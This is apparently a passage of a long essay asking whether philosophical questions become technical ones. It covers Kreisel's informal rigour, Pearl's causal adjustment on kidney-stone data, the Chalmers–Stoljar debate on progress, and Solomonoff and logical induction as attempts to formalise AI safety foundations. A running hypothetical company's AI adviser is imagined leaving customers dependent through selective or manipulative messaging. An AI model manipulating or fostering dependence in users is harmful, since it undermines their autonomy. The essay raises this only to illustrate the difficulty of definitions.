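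Most vague concepts have a lower and an upper bound of this kind, but no theorem shows that the two coincide. Every man over seven feet is tall, and every tall man is over five feet, but many men are between five and seven feet, and these bounds don't settle which of them are tall.

Kreisel's argument also addresses a worry about the standard definition of validity. As Dean and Kurokawa (2021) explain in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, that definition covers only interpretations whose objects form a set, while the informal idea covers every structure. Some collections, such as the collection of all sets, are too big to be sets, so an argument might pass the standard test and still have a counterexample in one of these larger structures. Kreisel's argument rules this out. If an argument has no counterexample among the sets, it has none in the natural numbers, so one can derive its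 conclusion from its premises. By the first premise of Kreisel's argument, it then has no counterexample anywhere.

Kreisel called this way of reasoning informal rigour and thought it showed that "philosophical proof" is possible. He used "formal rigour" to mean setting out rules and checking that people have followed them, and noted that it does not apply to the choice of rules or concepts.

Smith thinks that the idea of validity needs a good deal of sharpening before Kreisel's argument can start. People's first thoughts about what follows from what are a jumble. Some feel that everything follows from a contradiction, while others think that the premises must be relevant to the conclusion. The inference from "The cup contains water" to "The cup contains H₂O" isn't valid in virtue of its form, since "water" is one of the words we may reinterpret, but one might well have thought that the conclusion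 followed. Anyone who explains validity in terms of reinterpretation has already decided these matters. They could reasonably have decided them differently, and Kreisel's argument would not show that they were wrong.

The argument does not carry over to second-order logic, in which one can also generalise about properties. No proof system captures all the valid arguments of second-order logic, so there is no completeness theorem to serve as the third premise. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes add that logicians can interpret the same language using different systems of mathematical structures. They argue that without criteria for choosing a system, it is less clear that a technical result applies to the informal notion.

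Smith believes that a similar squeezing argument works for computability, though he admits in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010) that this is very much a minority view. Even if he is right, one would first have to take "what can someone compute?" as a question about step-by-step calculation with symbols, when it could have meant several other things.

### Causation

Causation is an old philosophical subject that now has a successful mathematical theory, much of it developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A well-known comparison of kidney-stone treatments, published by C. R. Charig and colleagues in 1986, shows both what the theory can do and what it needs from outside. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B was a newer operation through a small puncture. The table gives the number of successes out of the patients treated.

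| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 81/87 (93%) | 192/263 (73%) | 273/350 (78%) |
| Treatment B | 234/270 (87%) | 55/80 (69%) | 289/350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than treatment B on both small and large kidney stones, yet B did better overall. This happened because large stones are harder to treat, and three quarters of the A patients had them, compared with fewer than a quarter of the B patients. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. A patient who wants to know which treatment works better could cite either the results for each stone size or the overall results.

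Pearl's theory starts by separating two questions that ordinary wording doesn't distinguish. The first is how often patients recovered among those who happened to receive treatment A, which Pearl writes as P(recovery | A). The second, written P(recovery | do(A)), is how often patients would recover if doctors gave A to everyone, and only this question is about what the treatment causes.

To get from one to the other, we need a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Suppose the size of the stone affects which treatment the doctor chooses, and that size and treatment both affect recovery:

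size → treatment, size → recovery, treatment → recovery

If doctors gave everyone A, size would no longer influence the treatment, so we delete the first arrow and leave the others as they are. The success rate in each size group stays the same, but now each group counts in proportion to its share of all the patients. This gives the adjustment formula, where the sum runs over the sizes s:

P(recovery | do(A)) = Σₛ P(recovery | A, s) × P(s)

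Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones, or 51% and 49%. So the calculation is:

- Treatment A: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% ≈ 83%
- Treatment B: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.75% ≈ 78%

After adjustment A is better, by almost exactly the margin by which B had seemed better before.

It would be wrong to conclude that one should always adjust. Imagine that the same table came from a trial of two drugs, and that doctors measured the stones a week after the patients began taking them. Now the graph might be:

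treatment → size → recovery, treatment → recovery

In this story B works partly by shrinking stones, which is why so few of the B patients have large ones. If we compared only patients whose stones ended up the same size, we would ignore one of B's main benefits. We should then use the overall figures, 83% for B and 78% for A, so the same data would lead us to give the opposite advice.

No statistical test on these numbers can determine which graph is correct. Data can count against a graph if it implies that some variables are independent, perhaps with others held fixed, and they turn out not to be. But both of these graphs connect every pair of variables, so neither implies any independence, and each can fit any table. We reject the second graph for the real patients on excellent evidence that isn't in the table, namely that the stones were already there when the surgeons chose an operation.

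There may also be causes that neither graph includes. The A operations took place from 1972 to 1980 and the B operations from 1980 to 1985. If hospital care improved over those years, B patients had an advantage that had nothing to do with B. We can draw a graph with an arrow from period to recovery, but we can't adjust for period as we did for size, because hardly any patients had A in the later period or B in the earlier one. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, since chance would decide who received which treatment.

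Given a causal graph, an algorithm can determine whether observational data are enough to calculate a causal effect without further assumptions and, if so, supply the formula. People who disagree about the kidney stone example can therefore find the source of their disagreement, which is usually an arrow in the graph.

Philosophers still disagree about what causation is, however. Pearl's definitions take the arrows as given, so they can't explain, without referring to causes, why an arrow belongs in the graph. Some philosophers think causation consists of regular patterns in what happens. Others appeal to what would have happened without the cause, to physical processes, or to what an agent could change by intervening. One can use the adjustment formula while holding any of these views.

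The theory has also had more trouble with the causes of single events. If a gardener forgets to water the plants and they die, most people say the gardener's failure killed them. They don't say this about the neighbour, although the plants would have survived if the neighbour had watered them. Yet the gardener and the neighbour can have the same arrows in a graph. Joseph Halpern and Pearl proposed a formal definition of an "actual cause" in 2001, and later versions followed as people found counterexamples. Philosophers trying to define knowledge went through the same cycle, though their definitions weren't mathematical.

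### Solving, choosing and leaving things out

When someone says that a philosophical question has become technical, they may have any of three achievements in mind:

- Solving the formal problem. Someone has proved the theorem or done the calculation.
- Choosing the right formal problem. An answer to it would answer the question that people cared about, or enough of it for their purpose.
- Knowing that nothing important was left out. No further consideration would change the answer if someone thought of it.

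The first is the easiest to check. Other mathematicians, or a computer, can go through a proof line by line without considering what the definitions are for. But checking the proof will never reveal a failure in the other two. The kidney-stone calculation is correct whether or not stone size was the right thing to adjust for. Similarly, someone could prove any number of theorems about Solomonoff induction, an idealised mathematical method of prediction, without showing that it is a good model of how a real agent should learn.

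A good definition is easy to confuse with a complete one, because people often discover that they chose badly when they notice an omission. Trying two definitions on familiar cases can show which serves the purpose better, but knowing that a definition omits nothing requires some assurance about cases nobody has thought of. Before Ackermann described his function, which is computable but not primitive recursive, someone could have tested the primitive recursive functions against every familiar calculation and found that they included all of them.

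The company with the AI adviser would face all three problems if it tried to formalise manipulation. Its engineers might use Pearl's graphs to define a manipulative message as one that changes a customer's choice by some route other than the customer's beliefs about the options. Given a good enough model of the customers, they might then prove that the adviser never sends such a message, which would solve the formal problem.

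They would soon see that they had chosen badly. The definition still rules out the doctor's gently worded diagnosis and still allows selective truths. So they amend it, and perhaps after much work it correctly classifies every case anyone has suggested. Then they find that customers who have used the adviser for a year no longer check anything for themselves. The test cases had all been about single messages, and nobody had asked what effect thousands of harmless ones would have together.

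An argument like Kreisel's would protect the company much better, but it would require one exact condition that is clearly enough for manipulation, another that all manipulation clearly meets, and a proof that whatever meets the second also meets the first. Brainwashing at one end and honest, complete reasons at the other suggest plausible bounds. But emotional appeals, selective truths and habits of dependence fall in between, and these are the cases the company wanted the definition to decide.

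## How far the history of philosophy supports the claim

Logic, computability and causation are subjects where formal work went well, so we can't use them to estimate how often philosophical questions become technical ones. An estimate would require tracing what became of all the questions that were open at some past date, and there is no thorough study of this kind. Perhaps the closest is *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), in which the philosopher David Chalmers compares philosophy's record with that of the sciences.

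### Measuring agreement

Chalmers thinks it obvious that philosophers make some progress, and asks why they don't make more. His measure is "collective convergence to the truth" on big questions, which he builds up from several definitions:

- The big questions of a field at a given date are the ones its members would have called big at that date. In philosophy they include how the mind relates to the body, how we know about the external world, and whether we have free will.
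- Convergence is the growth in agreement, between the start and end of a period, on whichever answer is dominant at the end.
- It is convergence to the truth only if that answer is correct.
- It is large if it matches what mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists achieved on their own big questions in the same period.

He argues that philosophers have not achieved large convergence of this kind. He judges this by the questions that were big at the start of the period, because disagreement is part of what makes a question big now. If we looked only at the questions people argue about today, every field would seem to have failed to converge.

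To measure agreement at one time, Chalmers suggests something like a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Here Dₒ is how often pairs of people disagree, and Dₑ is how often they would disagree by chance. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions half of all pairs would disagree by chance. If people split 90 to 10, then 18% of pairs disagree and α is 0.64. If they split 60 to 40, then 48% of pairs disagree and α is only 0.04, so α can be close to zero even when there is a clear majority.

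For evidence about philosophers, Chalmers uses the PhilPapers Survey, which he and David Bourget ran in 2009. They sent it to about 2,000 members of 99 leading philosophy departments, most of them in the analytic tradition, and about 47% replied. Some of the results, with the questions paraphrased, were:

| Question | Most popular answer | Main rivals | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes, 82% | We can't know, 5%; it depends on minds, 4% | 9% |
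| Is there a god? | No, 73% | Yes, 15% | 13% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and determinism wouldn't rule it out, 59% | Yes, but determinism would rule it out, 14%; no, 12% | 15% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 57% | No, 27% | 16% |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes, 56% | No, 28% | 16% |
| What is central to ethics? | Duties, 26% | Consequences, 24%; virtues, 18% | 32% |

These figures include people who only leaned towards an answer. On 23 of the survey's 30 questions, no answer reached 60%. On the same assumption about chance, the split on whether the mind is physical has an α of about 0.13 if we leave out the "other" answers. Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020 with a wider group of philosophers and got similar results. About 67% favoured atheism, 59% thought free will compatible with determinism, and 52% thought the mind physical. Because the group was different,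 small changes between the surveys don't show that anyone changed their mind.

Neither survey can show how much philosophers have converged over the long run. That would require the same survey from 1809 and 1909, and similar surveys of other fields. As a partial substitute, Chalmers compares two old lists of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published 23 problems. By Chalmers's count in 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved seven more. The philosophical list comes from Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), whose last chapter contains his claim. According to Chalmers, philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of its problems, and have come close on almost none.

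The comparison isn't quite fair, since Hilbert was convinced that every definite mathematical problem could be settled, while Russell was introducing beginners to questions he thought might have no definite answer. But it still tests the idea that philosophical questions tend to acquire a settled method in time. Russell's list is a sample of questions that were still philosophical in 1912, chosen before anyone knew what would become of them, and most were still philosophical a century later.

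Some philosophers reject agreement as a measure of progress. Grace Helton's *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect* (2024) questions whether an ideal philosophical community would converge on the core questions. Helton imagines two large, busy and long-lived communities of philosophers. In one, nearly everybody agrees about what we can know and how we should live, while in the other no agreement lasts. Many philosophers, though not all, feel that something must have gone wrong in the community that agrees. Helton concludes that either such agreement is a sign of a defect, or our present methods are too crude to produce philosophical knowledge, however much we work with them.

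Arnon Keren's *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy* also disputes the inference from widespread disagreement to very little progress, because that inference assumes that progress means reaching true answers to the big questions. These objections may help philosophy's reputation, but they are less useful to someone who needs an answer. A company can't decide what its AI adviser may say to customers just by knowing that philosophers' disagreement is healthy.

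### New disciplines and the questions they leave behind

The most popular explanation for why philosophy has so few solved problems, at least among philosophers, is Russell's, which Chalmers calls disciplinary speciation. When someone develops a decisive method for answering a philosophical question, the method grows into a new field, as happened with physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics.

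Because physics was once part of philosophy, a defender of philosophy might count the successes of physics as philosophy's own. Chalmers replies that physics was only one part of philosophy, and the part where agreement was easiest to reach. One can also start the count in 1809 or 1909, after physics had split off. Several other fields split off later, but Chalmers thinks they resolved only a small fraction of the big questions philosophy had at those dates.

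How much credit philosophy gets also depends on how broadly people define it. Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Progress, If You Don't Care Whether It's Called Philosophy* reproduces a list by the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks there is plenty of progress in philosophy under other names. The list includes behavioural economics, information theory, cosmology and Singapore. Counting all of these would greatly improve philosophy's record without bringing anyone closer to knowing whether we have free will.

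Chalmers thinks there is something to the speciation account but gives two reasons why it can't be the whole explanation. One is that the new fields often left the big question unanswered. Psychologists can measure how quickly people recognise a face or how much they forget in a week, but they have done little to settle how the mind relates to the body. Linguists can work out how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words, but they have not really settled the deepest questions about meaning, such as what makes a word mean anything. Logicians and physicists came closer to answering the questions their fields began with. Researchers studying agency might build a successful science of how certain artificial systems behave and still disagree about what it is for one of them to have a goal.

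His other reason is that speciation doesn't explain why these particular questions remain. Suppose a hospital discharges patients as soon as they are well. This explains why everyone on the wards is ill, but not why one patient has been there for ten years when others went home in a week. To explain that, we need to know about the patient's illness. Likewise, we need to know what it is about free will that has kept philosophers from agreeing when astronomers managed to agree about the planets.

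Any forecast about the remaining philosophical questions depends on why they are still in philosophy. If only luck determined which questions people have found a method for so far, the remaining ones would have much the same prospects as those that left. Chalmers finds the luck explanation implausible. If the remaining questions instead share a feature that makes them resist agreement, the departures of physics and psychology are much weaker evidence about them. Even the successful departures took a long time. On one common dating, mathematics separated from philosophy with Euclid in about 300 BC, physics in the seventeenth century, and biology with Darwin in 1859.

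Chalmers considers several other explanations: some philosophical questions may have no objective answer, people may be using the same word in different senses, philosophers may get more reward for disagreeing, and humans may not have evolved to be good at philosophy. He thinks that all of these may be partly right, but that most don't explain what is special about philosophical questions. For example, evolution didn't obviously prepare anyone for abstract mathematics either, yet mathematicians agree about a great deal.

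### Premises that people can afford to deny

Chalmers's own partial explanation is that philosophy has few decisive arguments, meaning arguments whose premises and steps nobody in the field can reject without accepting something very implausible. Mathematicians have many because they start from shared axioms, and scientists have many because they start from observations that others can repeat. Philosophers also argue for strong conclusions, but an opponent can nearly always deny a premise without accepting anything very implausible.

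Formal and scientific results don't remove the difficulty, because an opponent can deny the bridging premise instead. One of Chalmers's examples is the effect of relativity on presentism, the view that only present things exist. According to special relativity, observers moving relative to each other will disagree about which distant events are happening now, and nothing in the physics makes one observer's "now" the correct one. So the argument against presentism runs roughly as follows:

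1. Physics does not single out one correct way of deciding which distant events are present.
2. If physics does not single one out, there isn't one.
3. If presentism is true, there must be one.
4. Therefore presentism is false.

The physics supports (1), but (2) is a bridging premise, and a presentist can reply that there is a correct "now" which no experiment can detect. Many people dislike adding something undetectable to the world, but the reply contradicts no experiment. Chalmers counts the case as one of the partial exceptions, where a scientific result seriously challenged a philosophical view, though the view still has serious defenders.

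He thinks that philosophical argument therefore tends to produce "sophisticated disagreement". People give up crude versions of a theory for better ones but seldom abandon the general view. For example, a utilitarian who faces a counterexample can move to a version of utilitarianism that avoids it.

Some bridging premises, such as the Church–Turing thesis, are hard to deny, and almost everybody accepts them. So the need for a bridging premise doesn't by itself prevent agreement. Agreement depends on how hard the premise is to deny, which varies a good deal between subjects.

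Chalmers finds exceptions mostly where empirical results settle questions about concrete reality, or where formal results settle questions in the philosophy of logic and mathematics. Such results produce consensus much more rarely in ethics and the theory of knowledge. Some questions in foundational AI safety research resemble the formal cases, such as what an idealised agent can compute or prove about itself. Others seem closer to ethics, such as what counts as manipulation or as good values. If Chalmers is right, researchers should not expect progress on the formal questions to carry over to the ethical ones.

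Chalmers admits that this explanation is shallow, because it doesn't say why the premises are so easy to deny. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen suspects that human beings aren't clever enough for philosophy. He argues that our record suggests our intelligence isn't much more than sufficient for it, and that it would be a coincidence if our intelligence were barely sufficient, so it probably falls short. Chalmers replies that we already seem to be barely clever enough for a vast range of questions in science and mathematics, so the coincidence wouldn't be that strange. He adds that if van Inwagen is right, people might still get answers by enhancing themselves or by building more intelligent artificial beings. Russell had left room for the same possibility.

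### Stoljar's solved problems

Daniel Stoljar is more optimistic. In *Philosophical Progress* (2017), he argues that philosophers have solved reasonably many big problems and that we should expect them to solve reasonably many more. He thinks people miss this because they confuse topics, big questions and small questions. A topic, such as the relation between mind and body, can interest people for thousands of years. Within a topic, people ask different big questions at different times. They also ask small questions that come up in a particular debate, such as whether a well-known argument about the mind contains a certain logical mistake. Everyone can agree that topics persist and that philosophers answer small questions, so the dispute is about the big questions.

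His main example is Descartes's argument that the mind is not physical. *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, a shorter statement of Stoljar's case, explains it in roughly these steps:

1. Matter is simply extension, that is, being spread out in space.
2. We understand clearly what extension is, from geometry, and what thought is.
3. Thought, so understood, is not a function of extension.
4. Therefore thought is not a function of matter.

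Stoljar is willing to grant (3), but scientists and philosophers came to reject (1) after Descartes's death. They concluded that matter is something that fills space, and what that something is remains an open question. This removed Descartes's reason for thinking that matter couldn't produce thought, and Stoljar considers the problem solved, though people still discuss the mind and the body.

He finds the same pattern in David Hume's problem of induction. All the emeralds that anyone has observed have been green, and we infer that all emeralds are green. On Stoljar's reading, Hume had three claims that cannot all be true:

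- A belief about matters of fact is reasonable only if it comes from perception or follows logically from perceptual beliefs.
- Beliefs about the future meet neither condition.
- Some beliefs about the future are reasonable.

Most philosophers now reject the first claim, because evidence can make a conclusion probable without logically guaranteeing it. Stoljar calls problems with this structure boundary problems, since they begin with a claim about the limits of what can be true or reasonable. People often solve them by finding that the claim put the limit in the wrong place.

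Stoljar makes the same case in *Philosophy* (Oxford University Press, 2018), a blog post that gives two examples from the twentieth century. W. V. O. Quine asked how words can have meanings if behaviour must determine what they mean and yet doesn't. Philosophers and cognitive scientists now mostly deny that behaviour must determine meaning. Philosophers of history asked how there can be causes in history if causes need strict laws and history has none. Donald Davidson and others showed how causes and laws could be less closely connected. Neither question has moved from philosophy to a science, although the later discussion of meaning drew on cognitive science.

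One objection is that each solved problem has a successor. Stoljar answers that this is true in every field. If a historian established that the First World War caused the Second, people would ask what caused the First, but the historian would still have found something out. The objection would be serious only if the successor were the same problem in new words. Stoljar denies that this is so for Descartes's problem, because the modern question about consciousness doesn't depend on the view that matter is extension.

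This may not be enough. Descartes wanted to know whether the mind is something over and above the body, and we still don't know. Later thinkers found that one argument for a separate mind fails. In Hume's case, the successor problem looks even more like the original. Hume also considered whether probable reasoning could support induction, and objected that such reasoning already assumes the future will resemble the past. Giving up the demand for logical guarantees does not answer that objection.

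Much of the disagreement between Chalmers and Stoljar is about how finely to divide questions. "What is the relationship between mind and body?" is one of Chalmers's big questions, but Stoljar would call it a topic. If we divide questions finely enough, we can count one as solved whenever people give up an assumption behind it. That would increase the number of solved problems in physics as well as philosophy, so it doesn't show that philosophers have done as well as physicists. Stoljar also chose his examples, so they don't show what proportion of their big problems philosophers have solved.

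The examples do count against what Stoljar calls the "womb of disciplines" argument, according to which a problem stops being philosophical as soon as people make progress on it. The people who rejected Hume's assumption about reasonable belief were largely philosophers, and induction is still part of philosophy.

### Answers that stayed in philosophy

Smaller results make a clearer test, because hardly anyone disputes that they are settled. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. As in the case of the stopped clock, its counterexamples are justified beliefs that are true by luck.

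Someone who trusts a stopped clock relies on the false belief that it is working, so one might repair the analysis by requiring that knowledge not depend on any false belief. This repair has trouble with the case of a driver who looks at a real barn in a district that, unknown to the driver, is full of fake barn fronts. The driver seems to rely on no false belief, yet many people hesitate to say the driver knows it is a barn. Philosophers settled that one analysis was wrong and went on arguing about what knowledge is.

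The other standard example is a mathematical result about the word "if", which the philosopher David Lewis published in 1976. Suppose someone is about to roll a fair die. How probable is it that if the roll is even, it is a six? One in three seems right, since three of the numbers are even and one of those is six. This is the conditional probability P(six | even). It is natural to suppose that the probability of "if A, then C" always equals P(C | A). Lewis proved that this leads to absurd results if conditionals are ordinary statements. Writing "even → six" for "if the roll is even, it is a six", we can apply the proof to the die:

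1. The roll is either a six or not, so P(even → six) = P(even → six | six) × P(six) + P(even → six | not six) × P(not six).
2. If we learned that the roll was a six, the proposal should still hold for our new probabilities. So P(even → six | six) = P(six | even and six) = 1.
3. If we learned that it wasn't a six, then in the same way P(even → six | not six) = P(six | even and not six) = 0.
4. Therefore P(even → six) = 1 × 1/6 + 0 × 5/6 = 1/6.

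But the proposal said that this probability was 1/3. The same steps work for any A and C, as long as A is compatible with both C and not-C, and they always give P(C | A) = P(C). So learning A could never make C more or less likely, which is absurd.

No one disputes Lewis's calculation, but the result remains part of philosophy, and philosophers disagree about what it shows about the meaning of "if". Some conclude that conditionals are neither true nor false, so they don't have probabilities in the usual sense. Others think the meaning of "if the roll is even, it is a six" depends on what the speaker knows. Its meaning might then change once we learn that the roll was a six, and the second and third steps would no longer be about the original statement. Lewis answered a formal question conclusively, but drawing a conclusion about what conditionals mean still requires a bridging premise.

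Chalmers calls both results small and negative, since they rule out specific views without answering a big question. He also informally asked philosophers over the internet for arguments that nearly all philosophers accept as establishing their conclusions. The great majority of the suggestions were arguments against a view. For instance, people cited the case of taking someone's organs by force to save several others, which counts against simple forms of utilitarianism.

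Stoljar thinks the complaint about negative results is confused, because if three plausible claims can't all be true, any solution has to reject one. This seems right about paradoxes. But people often want a positive account, and Stoljar accepts that this is a separate task. His example of progress on it is the idea that being conscious involves being aware of properties, which many otherwise different theories of consciousness share. This improves the available theories but doesn't settle which of them is true.

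The difference matters to the company with the AI adviser. The case of the doctor who words a diagnosis gently refuted one definition of manipulation, much as Gettier refuted a definition of knowledge. The company could collect a hundred such counterexamples and still have no definition to give its engineers, though it would know which proposals to avoid.

Some answers are substantial and positive. Chalmers suggests that philosophers may have reached consensus on whether all people are equal, and a commenter at Daily Nous observes that nobody now seriously defends slavery or absolute monarchy. These questions were once disputed. They did not become part of a science, and no one settled them with an experiment or a proof.

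Chalmers thinks the agreement among philosophers here reflects agreement in society more generally. The philosopher Agnes Callard sees influence in the other direction, writing that philosophy has "filtered into, shaped and organized commonsense, ordinary thought" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agnes Callard on why there is progress in philosophy*, 2018). Both could be partly right, and finding out how much philosophical argument contributed would take detailed history. Either way, people can stop treating a question as open without finding the sort of explicit method that Wei Dai's version of the claim requires.

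### Which methods produced the successes

Even if philosophy deserves credit for every science that grew out of it, that record is a good sign for present-day philosophy only if philosophers still use the methods that produced those successes. If those methods left with the sciences, and "philosophy" now refers to what remains, the achievements of astronomy are no reason to expect much from philosophy departments today.

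The historical record is mixed. *Philosophy's True Home* (2016), an essay defending academic philosophy, denies that scientific progress took away philosophy's subject matter, and stresses how much philosophers have learned from the sciences. Descartes, Leibniz and Kant knew the science and mathematics of their day well, and Locke and Hume tried to apply Newton's lessons to the mind, in what the essay calls "psychology-in-the-making". But psychology became a separate science in the nineteenth century largely through laboratory measurement, which was not how Locke and Hume worked. Turing's work on computability is closer to present-day philosophy, since a philosopher now could analyse a concept in much the same way.

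Philosophers have also adopted many new methods over the last century, including formal models, experiments on people's intuitions and close study of language. Chalmers thinks all of these led to new insights but none produced agreement on the big questions. So when philosophers borrow a method that worked elsewhere, it also has to suit the question.

Anyone who wants to start on foundational questions now has to care which field the answers will come from. If the missing method for understanding agency is mathematical, it would make sense to hire people who can prove theorems, but if it is experimental, the theorems may turn out to be about the wrong thing. Someone who wants to leave these questions until later might not care, because it makes no difference to them whether a philosopher, a mathematician or a machine finds the answer.

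### What is left of the four readings

The four readings of Russell's claim do not do equally well against this record.

- The definition survives, because no historical evidence could refute it. But anyone who holds it must say that Lewis's result stopped being philosophy once people accepted the proof, although a philosopher found it and philosophers still teach it.
- The report about labels is true of some whole subjects, such as physics and astronomy, and Russell's own sentence was about subjects. It is false as a rule about single questions, since philosophers have kept many of the ones they answered.
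- The explanation is partly right. Philosophy's record would look better if it still included physics and logic, but their departure doesn't explain why people go on disagreeing about free will or the mind.
- The historical regularity survives only in a weak form. Some philosophical questions do acquire a settled method, sometimes after many centuries, and the question that people can then answer is often narrower than the one they began with. Most of the problems in Russell's book have not acquired one.

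The weak form of the claim is not enough to support the case for waiting. That case depends on people finding a method for answering questions about agency, manipulation and good values in particular before anyone has to rely on the answers.

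## Attempts to turn the foundations of AI safety into mathematics

Pearl's theory of causation became a model for people who wanted to turn the philosophical questions of AI safety into mathematics. It is the opening example in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, a 2013 essay for MIRI by Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the institute. In AI safety, the philosophical starting points were hopes, for example that a powerful AI would be benevolent, would stay benevolent while it rewrote its own code, and would leave room for people's moral views to improve. Researchers had stated a few small parts of these problems exactly, sometimes only as toy versions that seemed worth studying.

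Muehlhauser thought people were fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but "much less skilled at turning philosophy into math, without leaving anything out". Two of his essay's examples, induction and cooperation, now have enough mathematics to check what the mathematics left out.

### Induction

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a formula for how strongly past observations support each prediction. We can apply it to the problem of induction, for example by asking how likely the next emerald is to be green after we have seen a million green ones.

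Write the observations as a string x, with 0 for each green emerald and 1 for an emerald of any other colour. Choose a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program, and let ℓ(p) be the length of a program p in bits. Solomonoff's prior probability for x is a sum over all the programs that make U print a string beginning with x:

M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p))

This is the probability that U would print x if we chose its program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, because any particular sequence of ℓ tosses has probability 2^(−ℓ). The predicted probability that the next emerald is green is M(x0)/M(x), where x0 is x with another 0 at the end.

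Suppose only two programs fit the million green emeralds. "Print 0 forever" takes 10 bits, and "print a million 0s, then print 1 forever" takes 25. The shorter program gets 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next emerald is green is 32,768/32,769, or about 99.997%. If the next emerald is blue, that rules out the shorter program and leaves only the longer one. The real sum includes infinitely many programs but works the same way.

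The method has a remarkable guarantee. Let h be any rival method of prediction that a computer can carry out, and let k be the number of bits it takes to program h. Solomonoff's sum already includes h's predictions with a weight of about 2^(−k), so whatever happens,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−k) × h(x)

We can measure a predictor's total error in bits, as −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the data. M's error can then exceed h's by at most k bits, however long the data continue. A rival that takes 1,000 bits to program can never have a total error more than about 1,000 bits lower than M's, so any average advantage it has per observation shrinks towards zero. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that this guarantee doesn't require the world to be computable, since it only compares M with computable predictors. Muehlhauser mentions "very sophisticated thinkers" who concluded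 that Solomonoff had solved the problem of induction.

One difficulty is that no computer can calculate M. That would require knowing whether each program will eventually print x, and no method can determine this for every program. We can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that prints x. The total approaches M(x) from below, but in general we can't calculate how large the remaining gap is.

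The formula also depends on the choice of U. If V is another universal computer, some translator program of c bits lets V run everything written for U, so M on V is at least 2^(−c) times M on U. The choice therefore matters less as data accumulate. But our data are always finite, and someone could design a computer on which "a million 0s, then 1s" is a much shorter program than "0 forever". On that computer, after a million green emeralds, Solomonoff's method would confidently predict that the next one won't be green. The formula gives us no reason to prefer one programming language to another, so we can't use it to reject this computer as contrived. We still need the bridging premise that hypotheses which are short in our preferred language are more likely to be true, and Hume's worry about induction applies to that premise too.

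Finally, Solomonoff's theory covers only predictors that stand outside the world they predict, as Nate Soares stresses in *A Guide to MIRI's Research*. Its hypotheses are all computable programs, but the predictor is uncomputable, so no hypothesis can accurately describe the predictor. This limit doesn't matter to an astronomer, whose predictions don't affect how the planets move. But an AI system runs on hardware inside the world, and people act on its predictions.

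Soares illustrates the problem with a game. One player writes a program for a whole universe but leaves a gap in it. The other fills the gap with a learning program, and the first then scores how well the learner works out the universe program. It is hard to say what should count as a good score, because the learner is part of what it is supposed to learn.

### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

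A reasoner inside the world is also smaller than the world, so it will often know the rules of something without having time to work out what follows from them. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone who hasn't calculated it might reasonably put the chance that it is a 7 at about 10%. But the laws of probability require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would then have to be certain of the digit too, to obey those laws.

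Garrabrant and colleagues replace these laws with a weaker requirement, which they explain in terms of a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. Each day a slow but reliable program publishes a few more theorems, and traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. A trader exploits these prices if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit its prices.

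This one requirement implies many properties that people had wanted in a good reasoner. If a sentence costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of getting a dollar, without knowing what the sentence means, so a logical inductor can't keep setting such prices. Or suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stays around 5 cents as n grows. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s and no efficient method can predict which, a trader who keeps buying will receive about 10 cents for every 5 it spends, so the price must settle at about 10 cents.

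They also found an algorithm that meets the requirement. Each day it combines a growing list of traders into one large trader and looks for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. This is circular, because the trades depend on the prices. For example, a sentence can amount to "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". At 40 cents it is true, so the price is too low, and at 60 cents it is false, so the price is too high. They therefore allow only traders whose orders change smoothly as prices change, instead of switching suddenly from buying to selling at 50 cents, which lets them prove that suitable prices exist.

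Logical induction improves on Solomonoff's method because a computer can carry it out and because it covers beliefs about mathematics, including beliefs about the reasoner's own later beliefs. In the limit, it also does at least as well at Solomonoff's original task of predicting strings, up to a constant. But it is extremely slow, and there is provably no general way to calculate how long one would have to wait for a good answer. Suppose that a computable rule gave, for every theorem and every margin, a date after which the theorem's price would stay within that margin of $1. The price of a sentence that isn't a theorem always settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. By watching for either a proof or a missed deadline, we could decide whether any sentence is provable, and Turing and Church showed that no method can do that.

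It is also less clear that this is the right formal concept than it was with the Church–Turing thesis, where several independent definitions agreed. Here, a single criterion implies many of the intuitive requirements that one group listed. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something about reasoning, but weaker evidence that it captures all that matters. Garrabrant and colleagues call it a "partial solution" and note that it does not decide which questions are worth thinking about next.

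### Cooperation between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives your payoff first and the other player's second.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

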